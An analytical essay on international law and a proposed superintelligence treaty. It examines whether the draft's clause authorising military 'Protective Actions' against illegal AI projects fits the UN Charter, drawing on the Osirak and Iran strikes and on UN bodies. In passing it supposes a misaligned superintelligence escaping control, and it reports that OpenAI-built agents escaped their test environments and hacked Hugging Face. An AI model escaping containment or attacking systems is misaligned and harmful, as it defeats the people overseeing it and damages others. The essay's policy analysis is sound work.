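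Training would also not meet Weller's conditions for an imminent attack. A government that trains a powerful model has not necessarily decided to attack anybody. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, would kill everyone, including its makers. If he is right, a government would be unlikely to build one as a weapon. The more plausible danger is an accident, and governments have not treated accidents as armed attacks. When fallout from Chernobyl crossed Europe in 1986, no country claimed a right to bomb Soviet reactors.

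The wording of Article XII makes the problem worse because it applies when a state "imminently intends" to begin work aimed at superintelligence. The imminent event is therefore the start of a project, and any attack would come later, if at all. Given the draft's presumption about unauthorised training, a party could use this article against a state that had only trained a large model.

Supporters of Protective Actions have a better argument on the third view. A superintelligence might escape human control soon after its creation and do irreversible damage. If it could kill everyone without a government deciding to attack, waiting for that decision would be pointless. But even a broad version of self-defence usually requires evidence of an attacker. Gill would expect concrete steps towards an attack, the ability to carry it out in the foreseeable future, and no other way to prevent it. A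 large data centre might be evidence of ability, but not of preparation for an attack.

The table shows whether another state could strike first in self-defence.

| Situation | Only after an attack begins | Before an imminent attack | Against a developing danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state trains a model above the MIRI limit, with no hostile plans | No | No | Very doubtful |
| A state is about to use an AI system to destroy a neighbour's power grid | Not yet | Yes, if the damage would amount to an armed attack | Yes |
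| A state is weeks from building a superintelligence that its own scientists doubt they can control | No | Probably not, because nobody has decided to attack | Arguable |

A state could also plead necessity, which excuses breaking a rule when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In March 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked off Cornwall outside British waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast. No government protested. However, bombing an abandoned ship at sea is very different from bombing a building in another country. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility also do not allow necessity to excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, so the plea would fail if the whole ban on force has that status, as many lawyers believe.

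In *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026), Khachatryan explains that once a breach is over, using force in response is a reprisal, which international law forbids. If a state broke the AI treaty by exceeding the training limit and then shut down its data centre, the other parties could take peaceful countermeasures, but they could not bomb the data centre as punishment.

### The Osirak strike

The clearest precedent, which Scher and colleagues do not cite, is Israel's destruction of the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad in an air strike on 7 June 1981. Israel argued that it had acted in self-defence, because Iraq would otherwise have used the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Like the argument for Protective Actions, this one defends attacking a facility to prevent a future danger.

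Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It recognised Iraq's right to develop peaceful nuclear technology and considered Iraq entitled to redress for the damage, but it did not impose sanctions on Israel.

The United States voted for the resolution, explaining that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or planned an attack. It added in the same statement, quoted in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, that a state's capacity to destroy another does not by itself justify defensive force. If that is true of nuclear weapons, it is hard to see how possessing AI chips could justify an attack.

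Supporters of Article XII could argue that a government hiding an illegal training run would have a weaker claim to sympathy than Iraq did. Iraq had joined the NPT, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had testified that its safeguards were being applied satisfactorily. But the American explanation depended on the lack of a planned attack, so a broken inspection agreement would not have been enough.

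The Council also called the strike a serious threat to the agency's whole safeguards system. An AI treaty would face a similar danger. The MIRI draft requires parties to gather their chips in declared facilities, which would give every other party a list of targets. Governments would be more reluctant to declare their data centres if they thought another party might bomb them on its own judgement.

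### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025, Israel again used force against a nuclear programme, bombing many of Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States joined nine days later. Negotiations over the programme were still under way, and Gill concluded that neither country had a valid claim of self-defence. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reached the same conclusion because Iran had not attacked Israel and was not about to do so.

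Some lawyers disagreed. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that Israel met the test of imminence, if that test covers the context of a threat as well as its timing. It relies on Israeli intelligence about a planned Iranian attack. The United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence, according to Just Security. Britain told the Security Council that the United States had acted to "alleviate" a threat, but avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful.

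A much larger war began on 28 February 2026. Khachatryan reports that the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in twelve hours and killed its supreme leader. Iran responded with attacks on Israel and American forces, and also struck civilian sites in Gulf states that had not attacked it. Khachatryan considers the opening strikes unlawful. He thinks Iran's first response against Israeli and American military targets was self-defence, but that its attacks on the Gulf states' own facilities were not.

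The U.S. State Department published its legal case, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, on 21 April 2026. The department's legal adviser argued that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025. On that theory, they did not need to show that a new attack was imminent. Just Security replied that President Trump had publicly declared the June war over. It also accused the State Department of confusing the law that determines when wartime rules apply with the law that determines when a state may resort to force.

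A footnote in the State Department's statement is closer to the reasoning of Article XII. There, the department argues that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack by a hostile government may come before that government obtains a weapon. The drafters of an AI treaty could make the same argument about superintelligence. However, the department expressly did not rely on imminence to justify the war, so the footnote is weak evidence that the United States regards this theory as law.

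Governments were divided over the US-Israeli strikes on Iran. China called the strikes "brazen" and Russia called them unprovoked aggression, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned both the strikes and Iran's retaliation, as OPB's *Here's how world leaders are reacting to the US-Israel strikes on Iran* (2026) reported. Canada and Australia supported the American action. Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that they had not taken part, but they did not condemn the strikes, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026).

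Several European ministers avoided the legal question or treated it as secondary. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) quotes Belgium's foreign minister, who accepted that the operation did not comply with international norms but called it justified for global security. Germany's chancellor said this was not the time to lecture allies. Spain openly opposed the operation, and Italy later joined Spain in rejecting its legality.

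On 11 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which demanded that Iran stop attacking seven neighbouring countries but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Khachatryan attributes the omission to the veto and does not read it as approval. The reactions also show a practical problem for the MIRI draft, which proposes the United States and China as leaders, because China condemned American military action against a dangerous technology programme.

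### Why these precedents do not change the law

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes as precedent for Protective Actions. They also cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that governments sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that such attacks are lawful.

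Practice alone does not create customary law. Israel and the United States have not officially acknowledged Stuxnet, so neither government has claimed a legal right to use it. In 1998 the United States and Britain justified bombing Iraq by citing earlier Security Council resolutions, but Russia and China did not accept that those resolutions authorised the bombing. Neither operation therefore supports a general right to attack dangerous laboratories. Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor provoked little protest, but Gill points out that silence does not create a new rule.

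The International Court of Justice similarly held in the Nicaragua case that when a state breaks a rule but justifies its conduct by citing an exception, the justification tends to confirm the rule. Israel and the United States invoked self-defence to justify attacking Iran, which suggests that they still considered themselves bound by Article 2(4). If the ban on force is peremptory, changing it would also require acceptance by the international community as a whole, and the reactions of 2026 fall far short of that.

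Governments might still tolerate an unlawful strike. Gill mentions NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo and the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 as possible examples. He would excuse such actions only if a negotiated settlement was almost impossible and the force used was no more than the emergency required. An attack on a laboratory about to release an uncontrollable superintelligence could meet that test, but it would still be illegal, and the attackers would be asking other states to excuse it afterwards. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* warns that other powers can copy every precedent that states accept. A government could cite an AI strike to justify attacking a rival's biotechnology or energy industry.

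### Consent given in advance

Force can be lawful if the state where it is used consents. In January 2013, for example, France sent troops to Mali at the Malian government's request to fight armed groups. A party to the MIRI draft would consent years in advance, possibly to an attack on its own government's facilities that it would oppose when the time came.

States have tried something similar before. When Cyprus became independent from Britain on 16 August 1960, it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Britain, Greece and Turkey. The three powers promised to consult each other if anyone broke the island's constitutional settlement. If they could not agree on a common response, Article IV reserved each one's "right to take action", but only to restore that settlement.

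On 15 July 1974, forces backed by Greece's military government overthrew the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey invaded five days later, citing Article IV. Cyprus argued that "action" did not include military force, and that the Charter would override the clause if it did. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention but did not interpret the treaty, and no international court has settled the question.

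The treaty allowed action only to restore the previous order, but Turkish troops have remained in northern Cyprus for more than fifty years. Article XII also limits the purpose of an attack and forbids permanent occupation, but the Cyprus case shows that such limits offer little protection when a powerful state interprets them for itself.

The African Union has a more careful rule. Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act (2000) lets it intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, but only after a decision by the Assembly of heads of state and government. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to seek its deployment under Article 4(h) if the government refused. The government refused, and in January 2016 the Assembly decided not to send the troops without Burundi's agreement.

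Article XII gives individual states much more power than the African Union's rule does. It lets one party attack another based on its own assessment of the evidence, and the Executive Council considers the case only afterwards. Article XII also covers attempts to build a technology that many governments want, whereas the African Union's rule covers crimes that international law already forbids.

#### Whether a party could withdraw its consent

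Supporters of advance consent argue that a state may limit its sovereignty by treaty, and that ratifying a clause authorising force is one way to do so. On this view, a party could withdraw its consent only through the MIRI draft's withdrawal procedure, which requires 12 months' notice. Otherwise a government could withdraw consent as soon as inspectors found an illegal training run, and the clause would be useless.

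Their opponents argue that consent must still exist when foreign forces arrive. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops at any time, without any formal procedure. Supporters can answer that the court did not treat a treaty as the source of that consent. But an attacking state would take a serious legal risk if it relied on permission that the target had publicly revoked. Revoking that permission might breach the AI treaty, but the breach would not automatically make a bombing lawful.

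Consent is more convincing when it is specific. A party could agree that, after a vote of the Executive Council, coalition engineers may enter a named data centre and disconnect its chips. A tribunal would be more likely to accept this than an agreement that any of 100 governments may bomb any suspicious building, especially if the host state had a say in the decision to enter.

None of this applies to non-parties, including states that have left the treaty. Two governments cannot waive a third's right not to be attacked. Paragraph 8 would not bind these states either. If a coalition member unlawfully bombed a non-party's data centre, and the strike was serious enough to be an armed attack, the non-party could defend itself under Article 51 and ask its allies for help.

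### What a conflict with the Charter would do to the treaty

A tribunal would probably try to interpret Article XII consistently with the UN Charter. The article cites Article 51 of the Charter and requires every action to be necessary and proportionate, so a judge could read it as permitting force only when the Charter already does. This reading would save the treaty but remove most of the article's military purpose. It is also strained, because the text endorses pre-emptive action and never requires an armed attack.

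If that interpretation failed, the Charter would prevail under Article 103. Article XII permits attacks but does not require them, so a party could comply with both treaties by not attacking. If it did attack, the AI treaty's permission would not be a defence to a breach of Article 2(4). The promise in paragraph 8 not to impose sanctions could conflict more directly with the Charter. If the Security Council ordered sanctions against the attacker, UN members would have to impose them despite that promise.

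If Article XII authorised aggression, it would conflict with a peremptory norm, and Article 44(5) of the Vienna Convention would bar the parties from severing it from the rest of the treaty. The whole treaty would then be void, including the training limits, chip registers and inspections. A state that wanted to escape the training limits could make this argument even if nobody had ever taken a Protective Action.

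Whether Article XII goes that far is debatable. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombardment of another state's territory, but lets the Security Council decide that an incident was not grave enough to qualify. A small strike on an isolated facility might fall below the threshold. A clause that also permits large military operations against non-parties is harder to defend. The consequences are so drastic that most judges would probably prefer almost any other reading of the clause.

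It is also unclear who would decide whether the treaty is valid. Article 66 of the Vienna Convention lets a party to such a dispute take it to the International Court of Justice, but the United States never ratified the convention, and China rejected Article 66 when it joined. Under the MIRI draft's dispute procedure, those two governments would judge the validity of their own treaty.

### The drafters' defence and the lawful alternatives

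Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left these dangers implicit in their draft, as is common in similar agreements, but they spelled them out because they consider deterrence essential. A government has less reason to start a secret project if it knows other states will stop it, and clear rules make it less likely to misjudge those states. MIRI also presents the whole agreement as a way to avoid war, since inspections and dispute procedures give frightened governments something to try before they attack.

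Scher and colleagues also argue that written rules restrain the states that use force. Paragraph 5 forbids regime change, for example, and paragraph 6 requires the acting state to identify its targets publicly. They believe that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty provides, so it is better to regulate their conduct in advance.

The argument about restraint is stronger than the one about deterrence. The strikes on Iran suggest that powerful states will attack without a treaty's permission, so granting it may add little deterrence. Permission could also make an attack easier to defend politically and encourage a government to act on weak intelligence. The drafters could keep most of the restraints without authorising force. A clause could require any party that uses force over AI, whatever legal basis it claims, to publish its reasons, spare civilians and stop once the danger has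 passed. Another clause could state that nothing in the treaty permits force contrary to the Charter.

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, warn that a superintelligence created while war is still normal could be used for conquest or wage war itself. They propose a universal peace treaty to reduce that danger. Such a treaty would not stop a reckless laboratory, but their concern is relevant to Article XII because a government that expects an attack on its data centres has a reason to hide them and connect its AI systems to its defences.

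For states that are party to the treaty, the most useful alternative to bombing is an agreed way to shut down hardware. Drafters could define more precisely when the coalition may use the remote switches that the MIRI draft already permits, and could require chips to stop working unless inspectors regularly renew their authorisation. A state could revoke its permission for an air strike more easily than it could defeat such a system.

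The options against non-parties are weaker. A coalition can impose sanctions, such as refusing to sell them chips, within the limits of trade law, and publish evidence of a dangerous project. If a private group is running the project, the host country's government can invite foreign police or soldiers to help close it. If the government is responsible and refuses to stop, the coalition can ask the Security Council to authorise force, but any permanent member could veto the request.

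Drafters who still wanted a military clause could put it in a separate treaty. If a court then found that clause void, the main treaty, which would contain the training limits and inspections, would be much more likely to survive. Governments could also join the main treaty without consenting to attacks on their territory, which would probably attract more members. The two treaties would have to be independent, because a main treaty that required its parties to support unlawful attacks would run the same risk of being found void.

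## How a treaty body would connect to the United Nations

Only the Security Council can order nearly every country to impose sanctions, so the organisation that ran an AI treaty would need a way to bring serious violations before the Council. Drafters could make that organisation part of the UN system, link it to the UN by agreement, or keep it separate. Their choice would determine what the organisation had to report, but the United States and China would still have vetoes in the Council.

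### Four legal forms

The World Health Organization is one of 15 UN specialised agencies. Article 57 of the Charter reserves this status for organisations that governments create by treaty and give wide responsibilities in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council, a UN body of 54 elected states, negotiates an agreement with each agency, and the General Assembly must approve it. Each agency's members still control the agency. The UN can ask it for regular reports, examine its administrative budget and make recommendations, but cannot give it orders.

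This form would suit an organisation that taught AI skills or set technical standards. It would be a poor fit for a ban on superintelligence, because security is not among the fields listed in Article 57. In 1993 WHO members asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, given the effects on health. In 1996 the court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. It reasoned that the WHO's responsibilities were limited to public health, and that the use of force and the regulation of armaments were matters for the UN itself. A specialised agency that inspected military data centres would be open to the same objection.

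The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is independent, but a relationship agreement connects it to the UN. It reports to the General Assembly every year and must notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. It must also give the Council information and assistance on request. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed a relationship agreement with the UN in 2000. Member states control both organisations through a small governing council and a conference of all members.

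A relationship agreement with the United Nations is the best model for an AI treaty with inspections. It would also give smaller states some leverage over the MIRI draft's Executive Council, because the General Assembly would have to approve the agreement and no country has a veto there. Governments without a seat on the Executive Council could withhold approval until the United States and China accepted stronger reporting duties.

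The Assembly can also authorise a linked organisation to ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions. An AI body with that power could ask the Court whether the clause on Protective Actions conflicts with the Charter, instead of leaving the answer to the United States and China.

Articles 52 to 54 of the Charter cover regional arrangements, such as the African Union and the Organization of American States (OAS). These bodies may deal with threats to peace that are suitable for regional action, but they need the Security Council's authorisation for enforcement action and must keep it fully informed of what they do or plan to do for peace and security. Lawyers disagree about whether sanctions count as enforcement. When the OAS imposed sanctions on the Dominican Republic in 1960, the Soviet Union argued that the Council had to approve them. The Council merely took note of them,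 which supports the view that only military measures need authorisation.

A worldwide AI coalition is not regional in any ordinary sense. An agreement among Southeast Asian countries to inspect one another's data centres would fit the regional form much better. The coalition's leaders would also have little reason to claim regional status. NATO's founders based their alliance on the right of self-defence in Article 51 partly so that a Soviet veto could not stop them from acting, and the MIRI draft cites the same article for Protective Actions.

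Drafters could also avoid any formal link. The WTO has no relationship agreement with the UN, only an exchange of letters from 1995, and no duty to report to the General Assembly. WTO members still have to obey the Charter.

| Form | Who controls the body | What it must report to the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agency | Its member states | Regular reports to the Economic and Social Council |
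| Independent body with a relationship agreement | Its member states, usually through a small council | Whatever its founding treaty and the agreement require, which can include violations |
| Regional arrangement | Its member states, with Security Council authorisation for enforcement | All its peace and security activities, including planned ones |
| No formal link | Its member states | Nothing as an organisation |

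A close link to the UN would make it harder to include Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips. The General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative in 1971, and Taiwan has had no seat since, though it belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory. Scher and colleagues propose copying the three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan could similarly declare that it considers itself bound by the AI treaty's principles and admit inspectors without becoming a party.

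### Registering the treaty

Whichever form they choose, UN members must register the treaty with the UN Secretariat as soon as possible after it enters into force, and the Secretariat publishes it. Article 102 of the Charter imposes this duty to discourage secret diplomacy. Registration does not mean that the UN approves of a treaty or considers it lawful.

Under the League of Nations, an unregistered treaty was not binding. The UN Charter's penalty is milder. Parties to an unregistered treaty cannot invoke it before a UN organ, such as the Security Council or the International Court of Justice. The court confirmed in 1994, in a case between Qatar and Bahrain, that an agreement binds its parties even if they register it late or not at all.

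The registration rule could affect secret annexes. The United States and the Soviet Union kept the exact coordinates of their missile sites in a classified agreement attached to their 1991 START treaty, and governments might want the same secrecy for military data centres. An unregistered annex would still bind them, but a party that found an undeclared site could not rely on the annex before the Security Council. Drafters should therefore put the duty to declare sites in the public treaty and keep only the locations secret.

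### How a violation reaches the Security Council

#### The nuclear route

Under Article XII of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a violation, it calls on the state to correct it immediately. It must also report the violation to every IAEA member, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can withdraw its assistance and suspend the state's membership rights.

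The duty to report leaves the Board some control over timing. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but waited until February 2006 to send the case to the Security Council, while European governments tried to negotiate. The Council demanded in July that Iran suspend uranium enrichment and imposed sanctions in December, fifteen months after the Board's finding. An illegal AI training run could finish in much less time than that.

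A referral may also achieve nothing. In June 2011 the Board voted by 17 to six, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China voted against the referral and could not block it, but the Council took no action on it.

#### The chemical route

A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of another party. The inspectors must deliver their final report within 30 days of finishing, and the convention's 41-member executive council then considers whether a violation has occurred. Substantive decisions require a two-thirds majority of the council's members, or 28 votes. The council can ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state fails to do so, the conference of all parties can suspend its rights and, in serious cases, recommend collective measures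 such as sanctions.

The conference must bring cases "of particular gravity" to the General Assembly and the Security Council. If a case is also urgent, the executive council must take it to them directly. Article XII of the convention gives the power to recommend sanctions to the conference, where every party has a vote. Scher and colleagues attribute that power to the executive council, so the Executive Council they propose has more power than the one they cite as its model.

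No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and 2025. The convention's most difficult case was Syria, where a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. Syria joined the convention under pressure from Russia and the United States. The Security Council ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons and said it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria disobeyed.

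Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine as a weapon. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have imposed sanctions, and later that year Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The Council's earlier warning had no effect because carrying it out required a new resolution.

The convention's members had more success acting on their own. In 2018 their conference gave the OPCW its own power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia opposed both decisions but could not veto them.

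#### The MIRI route

The MIRI draft has no comparable duty to report violations to the UN. Under Article XI, a complaint that the two parties cannot resolve goes to the Executive Council. Before it rules, the Council may have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection. Its remedies range from extra monitoring to recommending Protective Actions.

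None of these steps leads automatically to the Security Council. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues note only that the Executive Council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated". Article XII of the draft suggests appealing to the Security Council before Protective Actions. This adds little, because Article 35 of the Charter already lets any UN member bring a dangerous situation to the Security Council's attention. The Secretary-General can do so under Article 99.

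Formal referral is still valuable because it puts the findings of international inspectors before the Security Council. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented US intelligence about Iraqi weapons to the Council, and much of it turned out to be wrong. Governments would have good reason to doubt a similar presentation about a secret data centre if it came only from a rival. The drafters could require the technical body's Director-General to send every confirmed violation to the Security Council and the General Assembly within a few days.

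### Where a veto stops the case

| Stage | IAEA Statute | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a disputed inspection | Majority of the Board | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council object | United States or China can block |
| Finding a violation | Majority of the Board | Two-thirds of the executive council | United States or China can block |
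| Reporting it to the UN | Required after a finding | Required in grave cases | Optional |
| Imposing binding UN sanctions | Any permanent member can block | Any permanent member can block | Any permanent member can block |

Under the MIRI draft, the effect of these vetoes would depend on which country hosted the illegal training run. If it took place in South Korea, the case could lead to UN sanctions unless a permanent member vetoed them. If a French company had trained the model in France, the Executive Council could order France to give up the chips, but France could veto any sanctions for refusing. If the run took place in the United States, the American government could refuse consent to the challenge inspection, and there would then probably be no official finding to send to the UN.

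The Charter partly limits states from voting in their own cases. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement. The rule does not cover sanctions or force under Chapter VII, and Council members have largely ignored it for decades even where it applies.

A veto cannot stop the Security Council from discussing a subject, because placing an item on its agenda is a procedural decision that needs only nine votes. If a veto blocks action, the General Assembly can meet in an emergency session under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to five that Russian forces withdraw. The vote was not legally binding, and Russia did not comply.

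Drafters can make a treaty less dependent on the Security Council by writing penalties into it. The OPCW could suspend Syria because Syria had accepted the convention's rules when it joined. An AI treaty could similarly let the other parties cut off a party's access to new chips by a two-thirds vote. This would work against the United States or China only if they gave up their control over findings, which they would have little reason to do.

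Another approach is to reverse the effect of the veto. When the Council lifted most sanctions on Iran in 2015, it agreed that they would return 30 days after a participant in the nuclear deal reported a serious violation, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief from the sanctions, but not their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China argued that the three governments had not used it lawfully.

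The Security Council could adopt similar terms for AI, so that chip sanctions followed automatically from a treaty body's finding unless the Council decided otherwise. The permanent members would have to accept this before they knew which country would be accused. The United States and China might agree to terms that applied only to other countries, but that would deepen those countries' objections to the two powers' special status.

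### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has founded an AI organisation outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The agreement that 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 describes it as independent and intergovernmental, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

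TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among the organization's founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more states, including Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University, bringing the total to at least 37.

According to the Chinese foreign ministry, the organisation "follows the purposes of the UN Charter". The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) uses "guided by" instead of "follows". Neither phrase makes the organisation part of the UN or gives the UN any control over it. The Charter's purposes, listed in Article 1, include keeping the peace and promoting international cooperation. The official summaries do not mention the principles in Article 2, such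 as sovereign equality and the ban on force, but UN members are still bound by them.

Both summaries also leave out any relationship agreement, duty to report to the Security Council, or power to inspect laboratories or limit training. As described, the organisation is closer to a forum for cooperation than to the body in the MIRI draft. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but his presence did not create a legal link. The organisation's members could later seek a relationship agreement, which the General Assembly would have to approve.

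### Where states stand on a new institution

Several governments would prefer an institution within the UN. On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It calls on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. It also calls for mandatory testing before companies release advanced models, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents.

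Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders behind the statement, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) counts 20 countries and the European Union. The United States, China, Britain and France were not listed. The statement is not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. The phrase "under the UN framework" could mean either a specialised agency or an independent body like the IAEA.

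Other leaders proposed their own plans in that week's General Assembly debate. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose country had also endorsed the call, urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub to spread the technology's benefits. Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five four years earlier.

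That count comes from the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), which also describes the Security Council meeting of 23 September. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace.

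Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, said that talks between governments must not turn into "global governance" of AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China supports global governance but might still refuse to allow foreign inspectors into its own laboratories.

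### The scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the November vote

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, and neither makes binding rules. According to the UN, their purpose is to promote sustainable development and narrow digital divides. Their mandates exclude military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research and publishes an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other participants.

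In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States objected that the panel and the dialogue were a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to a UN meeting record (2026). The American delegate also said her country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

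The panel cannot inspect laboratories or give companies orders, but its findings could help bodies that have such powers. In September 2026 it described how a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Security Council could use an account like this as evidence of a threat to the peace. A state that had read it would also find it harder to claim that a similar incident was unforeseeable.

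At the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a way to reduce inequality. States could use later meetings to prepare a treaty, but they would need a separate mandate to negotiate one.

Countries have become more divided over UN action on AI since 2024. That year the General Assembly adopted one resolution led by the United States and another led by China, both without a vote, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. In 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a text on military AI by 166 votes to five, and one on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 to eight, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military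 Use of AI*.

In November 2026 Russia proposed a resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft covers only non-military AI and affirms the UN's central role in discussing it. Its sponsors also wanted to widen developing countries' access to the technology and stop a few companies and states from monopolising it.

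The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. The difference does not affect the result, because the Assembly and its committees count only votes for and against. Brazil, India and China voted in favour.

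The vote is a poor measure of support for an international AI institution. Norway had helped launch the September call for one, and Canada and Australia had endorsed it, yet all three opposed the Russian draft. Canada described its objections as mainly procedural. The European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had begun. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to attend the second Global Dialogue.

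The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026, but no vote had been reported by 5 December. The Assembly usually adopts what its committees approve, although procedural disputes can cause delays, as they did for some human rights texts in 2025. Adoption would not oblige any state to regulate AI or give either body new powers over laboratories.
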